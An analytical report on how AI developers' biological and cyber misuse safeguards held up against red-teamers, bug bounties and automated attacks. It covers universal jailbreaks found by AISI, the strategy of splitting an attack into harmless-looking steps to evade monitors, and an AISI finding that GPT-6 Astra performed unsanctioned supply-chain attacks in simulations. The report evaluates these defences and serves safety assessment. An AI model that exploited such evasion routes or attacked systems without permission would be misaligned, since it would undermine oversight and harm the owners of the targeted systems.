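In the final system, a linear probe takes over the first stage. A probe of this kind multiplies numbers from inside the main model by learned weights and adds them up. The main model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, against 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word is unlikely to block an answer. If the probe flags a conversation, the system combines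 the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a classifier works better than using either alone. Two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks, but the probe and a classifier share fewer mistakes.

| Version | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Cost of safeguards (original = 100) | Traffic refused |
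| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Those percentages are relative to different main models, so the fairer comparison is the table's drop from 100 to 3.5, a nearly 30-fold reduction.

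Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, makes the fall look larger than it is, because the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper. The version of the original design that Cunningham and colleagues attacked refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that version, but slightly more than the two versions in between. One refusal in 2,000 is very few for a general-purpose product, but a biologist will meet far more refusals than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

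Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. That is just over a quarter of the original design's rate per query, but with so few discoveries, luck could account for the difference. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, but this is even weaker evidence of improvement, because the original rate would have produced only 1.1 on average and none about a third of the time. The final system is probably more robust, because there are good technical reasons to expect it and every redesigned version had a lower rate than the original, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

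The result also depends on who was attacking. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. They thank AISI, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for attacking various versions but don't say what each found. Automated attacks have since also beaten deployed classifiers, as AISI announced in February 2026.

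### Biological safeguards on the newest Claude models

False positives became a problem again with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology at launch. The system passed blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model, so a false positive usually gave users a worse answer rather than no answer. Anthropic had accepted these false positives because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon.

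In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution for these classifiers to let through more everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. This percentage doesn't measure whether dangerous requests now get through more often, and finding that out would take a new round of red teaming.

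Later models have kept the same general approach. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. When Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described strong biology safeguards for the public model and vetted access for biomedical researchers to the less restricted one.

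Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, confirms that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The card's biology tests measure what the models can do, mostly without safeguards. On one virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. The card has a section on attempts to break the cyber safeguards but no equivalent for biology, and refers readers to a separate risk report for a fuller account of Anthropic's protections. Anthropic judges overall that these protections make the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe low, "but still not negligible".

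## OpenAI's biological safeguards from ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.6

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI faced a similar decision as it prepared to release ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses other software to carry out tasks. In the system card, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the company treated it as if it could, because each recent model had been a little more capable than the one before. It later put GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 in the same class.

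### The attacker OpenAI expects

OpenAI's threat model describes who might misuse a model and how. The two main attackers it covers are a novice who wants to obtain or make a known biological threat and an expert who wants to make or modify one. OpenAI worked with outside specialists to examine how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. It looked for steps that an attacker can't skip, that different kinds of attacker share, and that AI would help with a great deal.

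OpenAI concluded that an attacker would need to use the model repeatedly over weeks or months. It is therefore less concerned about a single leaked answer than about continued access, and it relies on frequent refusals and bans to slow the attacker down. For the same reason, it has focused on universal jailbreaks.

There is some evidence for this view. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that doesn't refuse requests. They rated its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but it got details wrong that could set a partly trained person back months. That person would have to ask the model what went wrong, which gives the safeguards another chance to detect the misuse.

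OpenAI's argument is weaker for more accurate models, because their users have fewer mistakes to sort out. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Two SecureBio virologists had already noticed that ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at combining background research, experimental design and practical help in one interaction. OpenAI's argument also fits its second kind of attacker less well than novices, because experts need less help to begin with.

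### A fast filter and a slower judge

GPT-6 Astra's two-stage monitor, a fast classifier followed by a reasoning model, began with ChatGPT agent. The first version covered only biology. Its reasoning model sorted text into three categories: weaponisation, which has almost no legitimate use; high-risk dual use, such as practical help with growing or modifying a virus; and low-risk dual use, such as general scientific explanations. The monitor checked users' messages, the agent's exchanges with outside tools, and the final answers.

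OpenAI measured each stage's recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. On text resembling ordinary traffic, the first stage had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. Recall matters more at this stage because the reasoning model checks only what the first stage flags. The reasoning model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65% on a deliberately hard test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. About a third of its flags on that test were wrong, which OpenAI accepted in order to catch more dangerous exchanges.

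GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity, as Astra's do. They pause suspicious answers and help the first stage recognise the topic. OpenAI trains them separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. Anthropic's similar probes made different mistakes from its text classifiers, which suggests why adding them might help, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much they helped.

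### Tests of ChatGPT agent

Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs attacked ChatGPT agent before its release and made 179 submissions. They judged 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk.

OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so there may have been fewer than 16 real failures. The 16 out of 179, about 9%, also isn't an attack success rate, because the red-teamers submitted only the conversations they considered worth reporting.

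AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and fixing. AISI began with o3, an older model with earlier safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI fixed all seven, but when it published the system card, it had not yet shared the updated system with AISI, so AISI had not been able to check whether it could find new attacks.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker get past some of the layers of safeguards. It considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole system.

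OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help despite the safeguards. People with a scientific or technical background outside biology took quizzes about making anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% with search engines and other ordinary resources. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. The results are evidence against an effect that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one. They also don't show how much a novice could learn using a working jailbreak from someone else.

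To test its account bans, OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its account review. The system flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned them all. This supports the claim that developing a jailbreak on OpenAI's own service is risky for the attacker. But people who send forbidden requests for two days are unusually easy to spot, and someone who arrived with a finished jailbreak could trigger far fewer flags.

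### GPT-5 and the jailbreak that passed every layer

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with the same monitor, and several groups attacked it. In one test, 19 red-teamers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI considered the information in only three of those reports specific enough to help with a weapon, and says its monitor would have blocked all three.

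Attackers on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts, and 277 of these, just under 1%, produced good jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and checked ten of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. A sample of this size can't rule out that about 5% of the reports, or roughly 14, would have got through. In 80 hours, FAR.AI found a possible way past the monitor, but using it made the model's answers much worse.

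AISI did better than any of them. It found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor caught most of these, but one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still fixing that one when it published the system card.

AISI's advantages probably explain much of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, use versions of the model with some protections removed, and switch off parts of the system. OpenAI had also turned off account bans for the tests. Between May and August, AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while it was being developed.

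OpenAI argues that these alarms would get a real attacker banned first. This depends on connecting the alarms to one person, which is harder if the attacker uses several accounts or the API, where OpenAI may be unable to tell whether a harmful request comes from an app's developer or one of its users. With GPT-5, OpenAI gave developers a way to label their users so that it could block one person without cutting off the whole app.

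### What 94.8% recall means

OpenAI reports that the complete biological monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the harmful exchanges in its test set, compared with 80.6% for the cyber monitor. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, because OpenAI built the biological test set from difficult examples, including borderline conversations and cases that its investigators had found. The 94.8% figure also can't be compared directly with the 84% from 2025, which was for the reasoning model alone on a different test.

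The chance that a monitor with 94.8% recall stops an attacker depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose someone asks 30 harmful questions, each with an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one gets through is about 80%, so an expert who needs only one of the answers, no matter which, will probably get it. The chance that all 30 get through is practically zero, so a novice who needs every answer will almost certainly fail, and the monitor will flag about 28 of the questions.

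A universal jailbreak changes this calculation because the chances are no longer independent. If the method gets one question past the monitor, it will probably work for most of the others too. Recall on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how long an attacker would need to find such a method. The main model may still refuse a request that the monitor misses.

The monitor also seems more likely to miss an answer when it has missed the prompt. Recall was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for answers. The overall figure is higher than both, so it presumably counts an exchange as caught if the monitor flags either part. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss only about 1.3% of exchanges (0.123 × 0.103). The actual figure is 5.2%, four times as high.

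Four private red-teaming organisations also spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found, but it doesn't say how many of the findings concerned biology. The universal jailbreaks that OpenAI reports AISI found were all for cyber misuse. The GPT-5.6 card therefore contains less evidence about biological jailbreaks than the two 2025 cards.

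### Safer answers and wrongful refusals

OpenAI also tests the model's own behaviour with the monitor switched off. A response counts as safe if the model refuses or gives only harmless general information. The table shows the share of safe responses to severe and dual-use prompts, and the share of benign prompts that the model didn't refuse. It includes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

| Model | Severe prompts: safe | Dual-use prompts: safe | Benign prompts: not refused |
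| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unsafe responses to severe prompts rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%, while wrongful refusals of benign prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The drop in refusals is a large benefit for biologists, and the monitor can still block many of the additional unsafe answers. GPT-5.4 was slightly safer than either model on severe prompts but wrongly refused 30% of benign ones.

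In an outside test of GPT-5.6, SecureBio found that Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 94.8%, because SecureBio used its own prompts and its own judgement of what a model should refuse. SecureBio also noted that Sol's answers to the high-risk prompts varied in how risky they were. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI allowed users to get, without a jailbreak, a good deal of material that SecureBio's biosecurity specialists would have blocked.

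### The bug bounties

OpenAI has also paid outsiders to look for biological jailbreaks since the release of ChatGPT agent. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical questions, each asked in a new conversation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. Participants had to be invited or have an application accepted, and to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the answers and all findings.

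The next round, for GPT-5, had the same rewards, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). This makes the contest more realistic, since an attacker whose jailbreak triggers moderation every time could soon lose their account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and limited testing to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that testing was due to run from 28 April to 27 July. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

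No results from any round appear to be public. Because the findings are confidential, the lack of published results could mean that nobody succeeded or that OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks participants found without disclosing them. Anthropic's bounties provide more useful evidence because the company published the number of participants, their estimated hours and the jailbreaks they found.

### Newer results from GPT-6

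OpenAI kept GPT-5.6's safeguards for the August 2026 updates of Sol and Luna and for the smaller GPT-6 models. But it trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks better and added a stricter setting for high-risk situations, in which the model declines a wider range of dual-use biology requests. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

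The improvement looks much bigger in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests. Without the monitor, Astra withstood 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking the most severe biological content, while GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 10.3%. But OpenAI had generated these attacks to break earlier models, so Sol's score was bound to be low. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

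Four private organisations then attacked Astra with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for working broadly and preserving the model's ability. OpenAI's detailed description of how it applied those criteria covers only cyber misuse, and OpenAI doesn't report how many hours of testing went into biology.

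## OpenAI's cyber safeguards from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it released its first model with "High" hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended systems or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI guards against hacking with the same kind of two-stage monitor it uses for biology. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026).

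### Where OpenAI draws the line

The rules for GPT-5.6 let users learn about attacks, debug programs and look for flaws in code, as long as a person leads the search. They forbid developing advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. They also forbid long automated searches for flaws, and chains of exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of flaws) against other people's live systems. The rules depend more on scale and purpose than on subject, so the monitor may have to judge a long series of exchanges that each look like ordinary security work.

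OpenAI concentrates on three possible disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. It also wants to stop people with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets.

GPT-5.6 was already capable enough for these easier attacks to be a concern. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It couldn't carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets on its own.

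### Six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5

OpenAI called GPT-5.5's safeguards its "strongest set of safeguards to date". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that drew forbidden content from the model for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many exchanges. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the jailbreak took six hours to develop. This is probably the six-hour search that the New York Times reported in May.

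The source of the queries makes the result more convincing, because AISI couldn't have raised its success rate by choosing easy ones. But completing difficult attacks also depends on how well the jailbroken model works, so getting every query answered doesn't show that the model can complete them.

The six-hour figure is a very uncertain measure of safeguard strength because it comes from a single search. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour, one success after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 237 hours for the true average. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards were nearly as strong as the biological ones that took AISI more than seven hours to beat.

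OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The updates may have stopped the jailbreak, but the test provides no independent evidence that they did.

### New jailbreaks in every round

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. By the launch on 9 July, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

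OpenAI says it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI reported. It makes a stronger claim about the findings of the four private red-teaming organisations, which it says it had fully dealt with before launch. AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

AISI's repeated success suggests that OpenAI's fixes stopped particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. The fixes may still have made each new jailbreak harder to find, but OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took, so readers can't check.

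Because AISI had grey-box access, the hours it spent don't show how long an outsider would need. Live feedback from the safeguards can greatly shorten the search for a jailbreak. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 possible settings, and someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough. An ordinary user who gets no answer is more like the person without the clicks, because they may not know which layer stopped them or why. Real safeguards don't separate as neatly as dials, so the 33-fold difference only illustrates the advantage.

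A single outsider with the same skills would therefore probably need much longer than AISI, but many outsiders can search at once. If one person would need 1,000 hours on average, 100 people spending 10 hours each would find one jailbreak between them on average, assuming success depends only on luck. The method of attack also matters. FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

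### What 700,000 GPU-hours found

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and OpenAI converts their usage into equivalent hours on an Nvidia A100. The total equals 1,000 A100s running for about 29 days.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It counted a success only when the attacker solved a task, which could take the model hundreds of steps using software tools.

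| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% | The model's normal ability |
| With the jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% | The ability left after jailbreaking |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% | What an attacker could do despite the safeguards |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, after fixes | 0% | Whether the fixes stopped this attack |

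The first two results show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's hacking ability. The 10.0% shows that blocking still prevented most of the harm, since the attacker solved only about an eighth of the tasks that the jailbroken model could have solved without blocking.

The 0% applies only to this attack. OpenAI knew exactly how the attack worked when it made the fixes, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would stop an unfamiliar one. AISI's experience suggests they would sometimes fail, since its experts often needed only hours to find jailbreaks that worked on long tasks. OpenAI doesn't report AISI's success rates on CyberGym, so it is unclear whether those jailbreaks would have beaten the 10.0%.

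The 700,000 hours cover all of OpenAI's searching, including the failures. OpenAI doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks it found or how early it found the best one, so the total also doesn't show how much searching it takes to find one. It does show that OpenAI looked hard, but AISI's results show that a search of this size can still miss important weaknesses.

### A monitor that misses one exchange in five

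GPT-5.6's cyber monitor missed about one in five harmful exchanges (80.6% recall) in OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set. The biological monitor missed about one in twenty, though on a different set of examples.

The monitor caught 74.9% of harmful cyber prompts and 79.8% of harmful answers. If all the figures come from the same exchanges, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points, from 79.8% to 80.6%. In biology the same step added 5.1 points. One plausible reason for the smaller gain in cyber is that an attacker's conversation can look like legitimate security work throughout.

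OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It found that the second-stage reasoning model performed about as well as GPT-5.5's, so much of the increase may come from sending more conversations to that model or from stricter rules, rather than from better recognition of attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding application Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

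### Why the number of turns matters

OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than about jailbreaks for single tasks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. If every turn needed its own jailbreak, and each took six hours to find, a 50-turn attack would require 300 hours of searching. OpenAI also expects that the model would perform worse.

Suppose an attack takes 50 turns, each with a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If the turns are independent and one block ends the attack, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of finishing (0.9^50). A 50% chance of finishing would require a 98.6% chance of getting past the safeguards on each turn.

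But the turns probably aren't independent. Suppose instead that a universal jailbreak works throughout 90% of conversations and fails completely in the other 10%. The average success rate per turn is still 90%, but the attacker finishes the attack 90% of the time instead of 0.5%. A per-turn success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often long attacks succeed, unless the tester also reports whether the failures cluster in the same conversations.

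The 10% result on CyberGym has the reverse problem, since a jailbreak that does badly on long tasks may still be very reliable for short ones, such as writing one malicious program. Blocking reduced the share of tasks solved from 83% to 10%, so the jailbreak kept about 12% of the model's normal success. If each task took 100 steps and a single block ended it, the jailbreak would have had about a 98% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13).

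OpenAI's argument also depends on attackers needing forbidden help for most steps. An attacker might instead divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and need a jailbreak only for the hardest one. OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Astra cover attackers who combine permitted steps across several conversations, accounts or products. OpenAI still gives priority to widely reusable jailbreaks but also tracks task-specific ones that enable an important step towards severe harm.

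### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity, one level above High. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the public version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took no more than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but didn't break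 into any fully hardened target.

A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more damage than one of GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It put more effort into making the model itself refuse than it had for GPT-5.6, when it worked mainly on the monitor. It also gave the monitor more context for high-risk users, so that the monitor can look for misuse spread over several conversations. For accounts that seem risky, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally allow.

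The table shows how the models performed with the monitor switched off. Safety scores run from 0 (clearly forbidden behaviour) to 1 (safe and permitted behaviour).

| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | Safety score in real chats | Safety score in realistic agent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 0.928 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 0.983 | 0.985 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 0.970 | 0.997 |
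| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 0.951 | 0.987 |

Refusals of cyber jailbreaks differed by only two percentage points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, well within the margin of error. With GPT-6 Astra, the share of successful attacks fell from 41% to 8.5%. Astra did not score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats, so the improvement seems to be specific to resisting jailbreaks.

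The cyber jailbreak test, like the biological one, favours Astra because OpenAI generated the attacks to break earlier models. But Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, which is better evidence of robustness than results on a fixed list of prompts. Luna's result is harder to interpret because OpenAI warns that some of its high scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

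### Attacks on Astra's full safeguards

OpenAI's tests of the whole system included old jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and searches for new ones. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, and the variations failed too. But the searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

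One part of this search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. The whole search therefore didn't necessarily take less effort than the 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that its newer automated attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

The four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra, which is encouraging after the repeated failures of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had tightened the criteria. A jailbreak now also had to preserve the model's ability to do the work, which OpenAI checked on ExploitBench. The testers may also have had less access than those who tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI says they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, but it doesn't say whether they could read the monitor's written reasoning, as the GPT-5.6 testers could.

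OpenAI's own red-teamers, who had access to Astra's reasoning and the company's internal rules, found new jailbreaks, so the private testers' lack of success doesn't show that there were none left to find.

### Stricter limits and vetted users

The safeguards also block much legitimate security work. Without special access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that involved building an exploit to prove a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Its success on authorised attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

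Vetted access helps defenders, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal a trusted user's account instead of looking for a jailbreak. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to switch on stronger account security. Daybreak Blue access still has limits. Astra with this access fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber requests, many of which were outside the programme's purpose.

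### What outside testers have measured since

The GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't report an AISI attempt to break the model's cyber safeguards like the one for GPT-5.6. Before Astra's release, AISI did test whether the model would attack outside systems without permission during a cyber exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI simulated all the actions and turned the cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks.

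AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards when it tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. Both models broke into it, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test suggests what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak that preserved the models' full ability, but not how hard such a jailbreak would be to find.

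SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along, so the classifiers had been making up for a weakness in the model. Until OpenAI fixed that weakness, the model would rarely have refused these requests if a jailbreak got past the classifiers.

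## Claude Fable 5: a narrow jailbreak and a government order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both after learning of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

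### What testers found before the release

Anthropic had good reason to expect attacks. Without safeguards, the underlying model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the best public Claude model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double its safeguards staff. Its cyber classifiers, like its newest biological ones, check conversations in two stages, and they send blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

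In its launch post, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that work was on a different model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar but not identical to Fable 5's. According to the Fable 5 system card, participants in the public part of the bounty made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which would help a real attacker.

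Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and it could backtrack when blocked. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that weaker models could usually do, so Fable 5's low figure reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

AISI made more progress against Fable 5 than any other tester described in the card. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI described these as interim results and warned that the times don't show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with other models'.

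Another outside tester tried 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single questions. Public jailbreaks therefore seem to have been of little use at launch, even though experts could develop a new jailbreak in hours. A third group, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The group needed five days to adapt a jailbreak it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards.

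Anthropic's summary of these tests became less precise within days. At launch it said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", and that AISI had made progress towards one. On 12 June, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, without limiting the claim to long tasks. AISI's method for single questions might already count as universal under a looser definition, such as the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.6's outside red-teamers. Long tasks matter more for serious cyberattacks, but someone who read only the later statement could easily underestimate what AISI had achieved.

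### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited urgent security concerns and barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from both models. According to Fortune (2026), the department used national security export controls, and the ban extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

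The government's reasons remain largely undocumented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government had not made the order public. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. At the end of June, the company said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

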